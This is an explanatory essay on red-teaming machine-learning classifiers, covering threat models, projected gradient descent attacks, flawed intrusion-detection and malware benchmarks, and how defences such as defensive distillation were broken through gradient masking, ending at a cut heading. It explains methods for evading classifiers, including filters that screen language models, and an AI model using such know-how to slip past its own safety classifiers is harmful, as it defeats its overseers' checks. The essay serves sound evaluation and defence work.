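# Red-teaming machine-learning classifiers: why tests against known attacks mislead, and how to test better

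## What it means to attack, defend and test a classifier

A classifier is a program, usually trained from examples, that assigns an input to one of several classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, security firms use them to recognise malicious software, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a language model and what it answers. In each case, someone who benefits from the classifier's errors can choose its input. Red-teaming means having people or programs act as this attacker to find failures before real attackers do. The easiest method is to replay existing attacks and count how many get through. Those counts have repeatedly failed to predict how well a classifier handles new attacks, and explaining part of why requires some basic definitions and a little geometry.

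The term "red-teaming" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists later used the term for hired intruders who break into an organisation's network or building and report how they did it. In AI the meaning is looser. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. That covers both a few experts typing at a chatbot for a week and an automated search through millions of inputs, so two companies that both report having red-teamed a product may have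 run very different tests. On language models, the attackers' usual tools are jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that the model reads).

### Decision boundaries and two kinds of error

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. An image classifier works similarly on a larger scale. It takes the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

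We can picture every possible input as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the standard research collection CIFAR-10, is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. The spam filter's boundary is flat because its total is a weighted sum, while a neural network's boundary can bend. Researchers call a classifier with a flat boundary linear.

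The filter makes a false positive when it blocks an ordinary message and a false negative when it lets spam through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless, so the number of attacks a filter stops means little without the number of false positives.

Attackers of filters mostly want false negatives. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrated attacks on spam filters to 2004. These attacks padded a message with innocent words, whose negative weights pulled the total back under the threshold. The message still advertised the same pills, but its point in the space was now on the other side of the boundary.

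### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The padded message is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a classifier get it wrong. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) includes a standard image example, in which a neural network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After faint noise is added, the network labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda.

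An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a photograph of a gibbon, and the network's answer of "gibbon" would be correct. A claim to resist attack therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats this as a matter of scientific method, because without a threat model the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute. Some attackers want any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. The author of a malicious program, for example, needs the classifier to label the program harmless.

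What the attacker can do is, for images, usually a limit on the size of the change. Write $\delta$ for the change, a list of numbers as long as the image itself. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single number in the image, while an L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the L-infinity limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker may then shift all 3,072 numbers by eight steps each, a change with an L2 size of about 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white has nearly the same L2 size, 1.73, but it changes each of that pixel's numbers by about 32 times the L-infinity limit. A defence that holds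 under one limit may well fail under the other.

Real attackers are not bound by either limit, as Carlini and colleagues concede. A malware author can change a file as much as he likes, provided the program still runs. The researchers defend the limits because they are precise enough to compute with, and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. But resistance to tiny changes is no evidence that a classifier can handle a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

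Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the architecture and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

A tester should assume that the attacker knows the design of the defense. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole design, so long as the key remains secret, because an army can replace a key much faster than it can redesign a cipher. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers. The defender may keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace, and an attacker should be unable to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input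 meet these conditions. A fixed secret list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the one he got.

A classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. Testing against the fully informed attacker is therefore useful even though companies do not publish the inner workings of their filters and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. Secrecy also protects a classifier less than it seems to, since an attacker can build adversarial examples on his own model and then try them on the target.

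### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with white-box access still has to find a change that works. The usual method for images is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It starts from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives the image $x$ a low probability of belonging to its correct class $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

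$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the image rises, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. The step size is $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed image if the step has overshot. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer: it descends on the loss with its sign flipped.)

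Torchattacks, a library of attack code, defaults to a limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, ten steps, and a random starting point within the limit. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, each number in the image can therefore change by at most 8 in total and moves by 2 at each step. Suppose one number was originally 120 and the random start moved it to 127. Its gradient is positive, so the step takes it to 129, and the projection pulls it back to 128, the top of its allowed range of 112 to 128. Another number, originally 200, starts at 197 and has a negative gradient. It moves to 195, which is within its range of 192 to 208, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The program updates all 3,072 numbers at once, then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, more than the range's full width of 16, so a number can reach either end of its range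 wherever it starts.

Shifts this small can matter because their effects add up. A small change raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ are the entries of the gradient. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the loss rises most when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$, because all 3,072 terms then increase it. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. If all the entries of the gradient are equal in size, the chosen change raises the loss about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as much as a typical random change of the same size.

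The search finds a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is decent evidence about the networks they tried, but it doesn't extend to a defence that makes the gradient useless without removing the wrong answers. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack within the threat model. A search can only give an upper bound on it, because a better attack could lower the figure. Defenders use the same search for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images.

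### Old attacks, tailored attacks and surprises

Suppose a company builds a spam filter that corrects misspellings before it adds up the weights. The company could test the filter on last year's spam. This is a static evaluation, a test against a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence. The people who wrote that spam had never encountered the new filter and had no reason to work around it.

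The company could instead hire someone to mount an adaptive attack, which means studying the filter and finding ways to beat it, perhaps with misspellings that it "corrects" into harmless words. Carlini and colleagues hold that an evaluation without an adaptive attack is fundamentally flawed, and that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is necessary but of very limited value. They reason that researchers tuned existing attacks on earlier defences, so those attacks may fail on a new defence only because nobody has adjusted them to it.

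Then a spammer puts the whole advertisement inside a picture, so a filter that weighs words has no text to examine. This is an unforeseen attack, a kind that the defender did not use when building the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard research outside a defence's stated threat model as useful, but they do not count it as breaking the defence, because the defender never claimed to stop such attacks. That seems a fair rule for judging papers, but the company's customers still get the spam. The categories can also overlap, since the picture attack may come from an old archive of picture spam or from someone who is actively probing this filter.

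### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose a tester adds random noise to an image 300 times and the classifier gets every noisy copy right. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 300 clean results is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0099. So the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this shortcut when someone reports a complication rate of zero.

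The 1% figure holds only if the trials are independent and later inputs come from the same source. If the 300 trials are messages from a spam archive, the figure applies only to messages like those in the archive. If they are 300 rewordings of ten basic ideas, the tester has closer to ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 26%. The 1% is also a rate per attempt. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 300 random inputs has a 95% chance of at least one success.

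A serious attacker searches for inputs that make a classifier fail rather than drawing them at random. Average-case testing estimates how often a classifier fails on inputs from some source, while worst-case testing checks whether any allowed input makes it fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

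How near might that fault be? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an exact answer for linear classifiers. Add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an image, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

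$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the clean image, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the images the tester tried. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, and very little of it falls along the one direction that leads to the boundary. The attacker spends everything on that direction.

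Running ten thousand times as many trials would only roughly double the safe distance. Three million clean trials would put the error rate below one in a million, and the same formula then gives a distance of 0.48.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images on the networks they examined sat close to the prediction for a linear classifier. One network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and the copies were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. A gradient search for the same wrong label found it at a distance of 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. They conclude that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two symptoms of one weakness, so a measured error rate in random noise is a useful warning. Finding no errors in a noise test is much less informative, because the true error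 rate remains unknown.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, which puts its failure rate below about 1.5 in ten million. They still found errors using projected gradient descent, which they confined to the sphere so that every point they tried was a legitimate input. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

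This is a toy problem, and the results do not show that such errors are inevitable. The search found none in fewer than 100 dimensions. A simpler network, with a structure that suited the task and enough training data, learned a boundary with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues could verify this because they could write that network's boundary as an equation. Nobody can do the same for a spam filter or an image model of realistic size. A tester who searches one of these and finds nothing also has no counterpart to the rule of three, because the distribution of future attacks is unknown.

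## How information security tested its detectors, from 1998

Testers can estimate how a detector will handle future attacks by hiding some current ones from its builders. In 1998, computer security researchers tried this on a large scale with intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network or a computer and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. Some of these programs look for signatures, which are patterns that experts have written down from known attacks. Others do anomaly detection, in which the program learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs. In principle, an anomaly detector can catch an attack nobody has seen before.

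### The simulated air base

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which was funding research on such systems, sponsored MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare them. Recordings from a real military base would have exposed private mail, so the laboratory simulated a fictional one, Eyrie Air Force Base. Software imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Lincoln's staff launched attacks amid this traffic. The competing research groups received several weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, and later two weeks of unlabelled traffic as the test. The test included both new kinds of attack and kinds the groups had seen in the labelled data.

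In 1998 the results depended on the category of attack. For attempts to crash or flood a machine, and for outsiders' attempts to get into one, detection was roughly 80% for old attacks and below 25% for new ones, even at high false alarm rates. For network scans, and for users who tried to seize administrator rights, the best systems caught more than 60% of both old and new attacks.

Lincoln then designed the 1999 round around new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports results for the best system in each category at ten false alarms a day. Average detection fell from 72% for old attacks to 19% for new ones. The 19% is a rough figure, because the comparison covered only 45 new attacks, against 113 old ones. It also overstates how well any single system did, since none was best in every category.

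The groups later explained why their systems had missed attacks. Signatures for old attacks did not match new ones, or even variants of the old ones. Rules for detecting network scans raised an alarm only above a certain speed, so an attacker could collect much the same information by scanning slowly. Some systems never examined the protocol that an attack used. But one anomaly detector, which learned the usual sequences of requests that programs make to the operating system, caught all 11 attempts to seize administrator rights on a machine running Solaris, a version of Unix. Two rule-based systems did equally well there.

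*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, the main critique of the evaluations, published by the computer scientist John McHugh in 2000, gave a reason not to read too much into the misses. McHugh pointed out that the sponsors had told the groups to work on algorithms rather than complete sets of signatures, so many of the gaps were deliberate and a commercial product would have filled them. But filling a gap requires knowing about the attack, and McHugh conceded that this did not solve the problem of new attacks. He accepted that the systems were very poor at detecting them, but complained that the evaluators could probably have learned this with much less effort.

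### A detector that should not have worked

The false alarm figures had weaker support. McHugh found no sign that anyone had checked whether the simulated traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, some of which look just like attacks. McHugh also estimated the simulated base's traffic at only a few tens of kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Lincoln reported false alarms per day, which increase with traffic, and McHugh thought busier networks might see ten to a hundred times as many. Lippmann and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own low rates.

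Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, found that the simulation also contained clues that revealed the attacks. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection, records every value that appears in training, and raises an alarm at any other value. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

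The trick worked because the attack-free training traffic contained connections from only 29 outside addresses. A real university server that Mahoney and Chan monitored for ten weeks received connections from 24,924. In the simulation an unfamiliar address was a good sign of an attack, but on a public web server it usually means a new visitor. Many attacks also differed from ordinary traffic in a packet counter that drops by one at every router. Their counter was one lower, probably because Lincoln had generated the attacks on a different physical machine.

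When Mahoney and Chan mixed the university's traffic into the simulation, the address detector caught nothing. They also tested LERAD, a serious anomaly detector of their own. Its detections fell from 87 to 30, but the share that made sense given how the attack worked rose from 56% to 83%. They judged what made sense by guidelines they called somewhat subjective, and their real traffic came from one server, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other networks. These limits barely affect the address detector's result. Even when a test uses attacks that are new to a detector, it can still measure how well the detector recognises signs of the laboratory setup. The same problem has since turned up in the datasets used for language-model guard classifiers.

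By then, more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 collection. A processed part of it became the basis of a machine-learning contest in 1999, and researchers were still using the contest data to test new detectors in 2003.

### One attack in 100,000 events

Even if a simulation is perfectly faithful, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless events could still be useless when attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack. In ten million events, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

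Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), derived this effect from Bayes' theorem. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

The base rate $P(I)$ is a property of the network, and the other two rates are properties of the detector. The fallacy gets its name because people tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such probabilities in their heads. A test set can encourage this mistake, because if half of its events were attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

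Axelsson worked through the example of a small site with a few tens of workstations, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms drops to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion.

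How bad this is in practice depends on what counts as an event. McHugh reported the objection that a system can first throw out all the packets that could not possibly carry an attack, which leaves it far fewer uncertain decisions and lets it tolerate a higher error rate on each. He did not entirely reject this, and noted that DARPA had set a target of 0.1% false alarms without specifying 0.1% of what. Axelsson also guessed that security staff would stop trusting a system whose alarms were wrong half the time, though his arithmetic doesn't depend on this. He had found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills.

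### Why operators left anomaly detectors on the shelf

Researchers kept publishing learned anomaly detectors with good scores, but few organisations ran them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendations, spam filtering and reading printed text but not in network intrusion detection.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has only normal traffic to learn from. That would be enough only if the traffic covered all normal behaviour, and network traffic is so varied that a new application or a large backup can look more unusual than a break-in.

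Mistakes are also more serious in intrusion detection. A shopper ignores a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. When a detector reports unusual traffic, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised researchers who use machine learning to pick a narrow kind of attack, test on real traffic, and look beyond a detector's score to find out why it makes its decisions, which is how Mahoney and Chan had exposed the address shortcut.

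Sommer and Paxson argued from the literature and from long experience of running such systems. They didn't measure how much each obstacle contributed, so their account is best read as a set of plausible causes. But it fits the DARPA episode well, since an operator couldn't predict from the published scores how many false alarms he would get on his own network.

### Training on the future

Malware classifiers avoid one of these difficulties because they learn from both harmful and harmless programs. By the late 2010s, researchers reported scores of up to 0.99 on Android apps. The score was usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of malware the classifier catches).

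Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, suspected that classifiers were being trained on apps newer than some of those they were tested on. In cross-validation, the usual procedure, the researcher shuffles all the apps, splits them into perhaps ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Shuffling mixes the years together. Malware comes in families of close relatives, so a classifier trained on one member of a family will probably recognise the others. But a company that installs a classifier today has no examples of the families that will appear next year.

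To measure the effect, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and reran two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. With 10% malware in both the training and the test data, the F1 scores were as follows.

| How the apps were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
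| Test apps newer than training apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Testing on older apps still inflates the score, because a classifier trained on recent members of a family easily detects earlier ones.

A detector's score also depends on the proportion of malware in the test. MaMaDroid's published F1 score of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious, whereas Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android of between 6% and 18.8%. When they repeated the experiment with 90% malware in both the training and the test data, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in the correct time order. But a program that calls every app malware would do about as well on that test, with a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of about 0.95. On a test with 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

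Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All the training apps must predate the test apps, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. The second condition matters because, if the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a classifier can score well just by detecting newer Android features. They also proposed AUT (area under time), which summarises a score over the months of the test in a single number, so a classifier that starts well but gets worse quickly scores lower.

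*TESSERACT* counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. It left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection it drew from. Those are presumably among the hardest to judge, so leaving them out made the test easier. In *TESSERACT*'s extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) enlarged the Android data to 259,230 apps and extended it to the end of 2018. They again found that performance could drop by up to 50% under realistic conditions, but they saw weaker drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files. So the error from testing in the wrong order varies a good deal between kinds of malware. They proposed regular retraining and retuning, which helps once examples of the new malware exist.

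These problems extended beyond Android. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of real use, and 73% had at least some data snooping, meaning that the classifier's training used information that would not be available in practice. More than half had some problem with laboratory-only testing or with the threat model.

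Several of the researchers had also worked on TESSERACT, so this confirmation is not wholly independent. A pitfall also does not by itself make a paper's conclusion wrong. Arp and his co-authors examined the consequences of the pitfalls in four case studies. In one, a simple statistical rule based on packet rate detected network attacks as well as an elaborate set of neural networks did, so the original test had been too easy to show whether the neural networks were worth using.

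### Replaying known intruders

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group step by step on a network where vendors have installed their commercial security products, and record what each product detects.

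This is much more realistic than a list of isolated attacks, because the steps build on each other as they would in a real break-in. But it is still a static evaluation. MITRE takes the script from reports of what the group did, and its staff do not search for a way around each product, although a real intruder who met resistance would try something else. In the early rounds, vendors also knew beforehand which group they would face.

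MITRE publishes detailed results without an overall score or ranking, so vendors compute their own scores, and several have advertised 100% detection from the same round. Until 2024 the evaluations did not count false alarms, so a product could do well by flagging nearly everything. The 2024 round added harmless activity to the test.

In 2025 MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking help desks, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. It also extended the test to cloud services. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne had regularly taken part before but stayed out that year, so buyers could not use the results to compare three of the best-known products with the rest.

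A good result is evidence that a product can detect the techniques in the script when its own vendor has set it up. This is useful because intruders reuse techniques. But the evaluations do not track break-ins among customers, so they do not measure how a vendor's result relates to the protection its customers get.

### Claims of security and claims of insecurity

Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, traced some of the field's troubles to an asymmetry in the evidence. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack may work however many have failed.

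A claim that a precaution is necessary for security cannot be refuted, even if it is false. If an expert says, "You are not secure unless you do Y," refuting this would require showing that some system is secure without Y, and nobody can ever show that a system is secure. Herley and van Oorschot worried that the field therefore keeps adding precautions and has trouble getting rid of the useless ones.

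For decades, organisations made people change their passwords every few months. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter (2010) studied former users' passwords at a university and found that an attacker who knew an old password could often guess its replacement. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against routine changes. So evidence can persuade people to drop a precaution, though it took a long time here. The study tested how much the rule slows down a particular kind of attacker, which is a narrower question than whether a system without the rule is secure.

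The same approach works for detectors. No test can show that a system is secure, but a test can support or refute the claim that it catches at least 70% of the attacks in a particular collection, with at most ten false alarms a day on a particular network. However, customers care about attacks outside the collection.

Cryptographers have a stronger reply because they can prove security under stated assumptions. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme is a simple example. The owner of the key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product $N$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender computes $m^2 \bmod N$, the remainder when $m^2$ is divided by $N$. Reading the message requires finding a square root of that remainder modulo $N$.

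Suppose someone has a program that finds square roots modulo $N$. They can pick a random number $r$, compute $r^2 \bmod N$, and give the result to the program. There are normally four possible roots, and nothing in the program's input shows which one they started from. About half the time it returns a root $s$ that is neither $r$ nor $-r$, and then the greatest common divisor of $r - s$ and $N$ is one of the secret primes. Any method of finding the roots can therefore be used to factor $N$. If factoring is infeasible, so is every such method, including those nobody has thought of yet, which testing could not establish.

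The guarantee covers only the attacker in the model, who sees only encrypted messages. If he can also submit numbers of his choice and see them decrypted, he no longer needs a program of his own. He submits $r^2 \bmod N$, receives a root, and factors $N$ by the same steps as in the proof. This breaks the system even though the theorem is still true. Herley and van Oorschot answered the cryptographers along these lines. A proof concerns a mathematical model, and it cannot show whether a real system and its attackers fit that model.

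Even stating the theorem is difficult for a classifier. Rabin could define exactly what it means to recover a message, but nobody has a formula for which emails people would call spam or which pictures they would call a panda. Proofs about classifiers therefore cover narrower claims, such as that no change below a given size will alter the label of a given image.

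## Image-classifier defences and the attacks that broke them, 2013–2018

Very few image classifiers come with a proof of even that narrow kind, so their defenders have mostly relied on showing that attacks fail. But an attack can fail either because the classifier has no errors within reach or because the search missed the errors that exist. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers repeatedly concluded that a classifier was sound when the search had missed its errors.

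Searching with gradients began as a testing method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues offered it to designers as a way to compare classifiers under attack before choosing one. In one example, they altered a handwritten 3 so that a support vector machine, then a popular kind of classifier, classified it as a 7, although a person would still see a 3. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, gradient search alone had little success against neural networks, but it worked very well once the researchers added a term that pulled the altered input towards real examples of the class they wanted to imitate. A tester who had stopped at the first search would have thought the networks much safer than they were.

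Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small to notice could make image networks give wrong answers. They were puzzled that a network could do so well on new test images and still fail on near-identical copies. They guessed that images that cause such errors are extremely rare, so a test set almost never contains one, but are spread so densely that nearly every test image has one close by.

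### The first defences

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried to clean images before classifying them. Using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, they trained an autoencoder (a network that outputs an image the same size as its input) to turn attacked digits back into the originals. This cut one classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 99.9% to 2.3%.

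Then they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network. The combined system was easier to fool than the original classifier, requiring a change of 0.049 on their measure instead of 0.084, even though it corrected nearly all the old attacks. Their next design penalised the network during training if its output varied too much with its input. This raised the required change to 0.107, but the attack still always succeeded.

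Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which is projected gradient descent with a single step as large as the limit allows. It needed much less computation than earlier attacks, so they could keep attacking the network as it trained and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. The error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network did become more resistant to the fast gradient sign method, but it had trained on that attack, so the result was little evidence that it would resist stronger ones.

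### Defensive distillation

A defence called defensive distillation looked much stronger. To follow it, we need the last step of a neural network, which turns a raw score $z_i$ for each class (a logit) into a probability:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. They then trained a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. A sloppy 7, for example, might be labelled "60% a 7, 40% a 1". They expected such labels to produce a smoother classifier that reacted less to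 small changes in the input. After training, they set the second network's temperature back to 1 for use.

One test of defensive distillation used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to 112 pixels per image. The attack tried to turn each of 100 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images into all nine wrong classes. Distillation cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the model's gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

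That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation with a small change to the attack from the original tests. They had asked why that attack failed, and found that it was mostly because of the size of the network's scores. A network trained at temperature 100 learns scores about 100 times as large as usual, because training divides them by 100, and they stay large when the temperature goes back to 1.

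If an ordinary network's top score beats the runner-up by 5, the runner-up's probability is about 0.7%, and an attack can follow the gradient to raise it. In the distilled network the lead is 500, and the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-217}$. A standard 32-bit number can't hold a value that small, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though the change to the image needed to fool the network may be no larger than before.

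Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the probabilities. This doesn't change the network's answer, because the highest score is still the highest. With two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered about 36 of the 784 pixels on average. On an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels altered. The comparison is a little unfair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

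A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, which limited the number of changed pixels, the L2 size of the change and its L-infinity size respectively. All three succeeded on every image tried, with or without distillation. The paper also showed that higher distillation temperatures had made the old attack break down more often without moving errors farther from the original images. In the original tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success on MNIST from 91% to 0.45%, which looked like strong evidence that the defence worked. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest error found was −0.05.

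The fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores, and they could not explain why.

Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an undefended network, chose ones that it got wrong with high confidence, and found that they fooled the distilled network too. Four of the five inventors of defensive distillation reached a similar result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), using adversarial examples built on a substitute model. They called the general weakness gradient masking, which means that a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the inputs that the model gets wrong.

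### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

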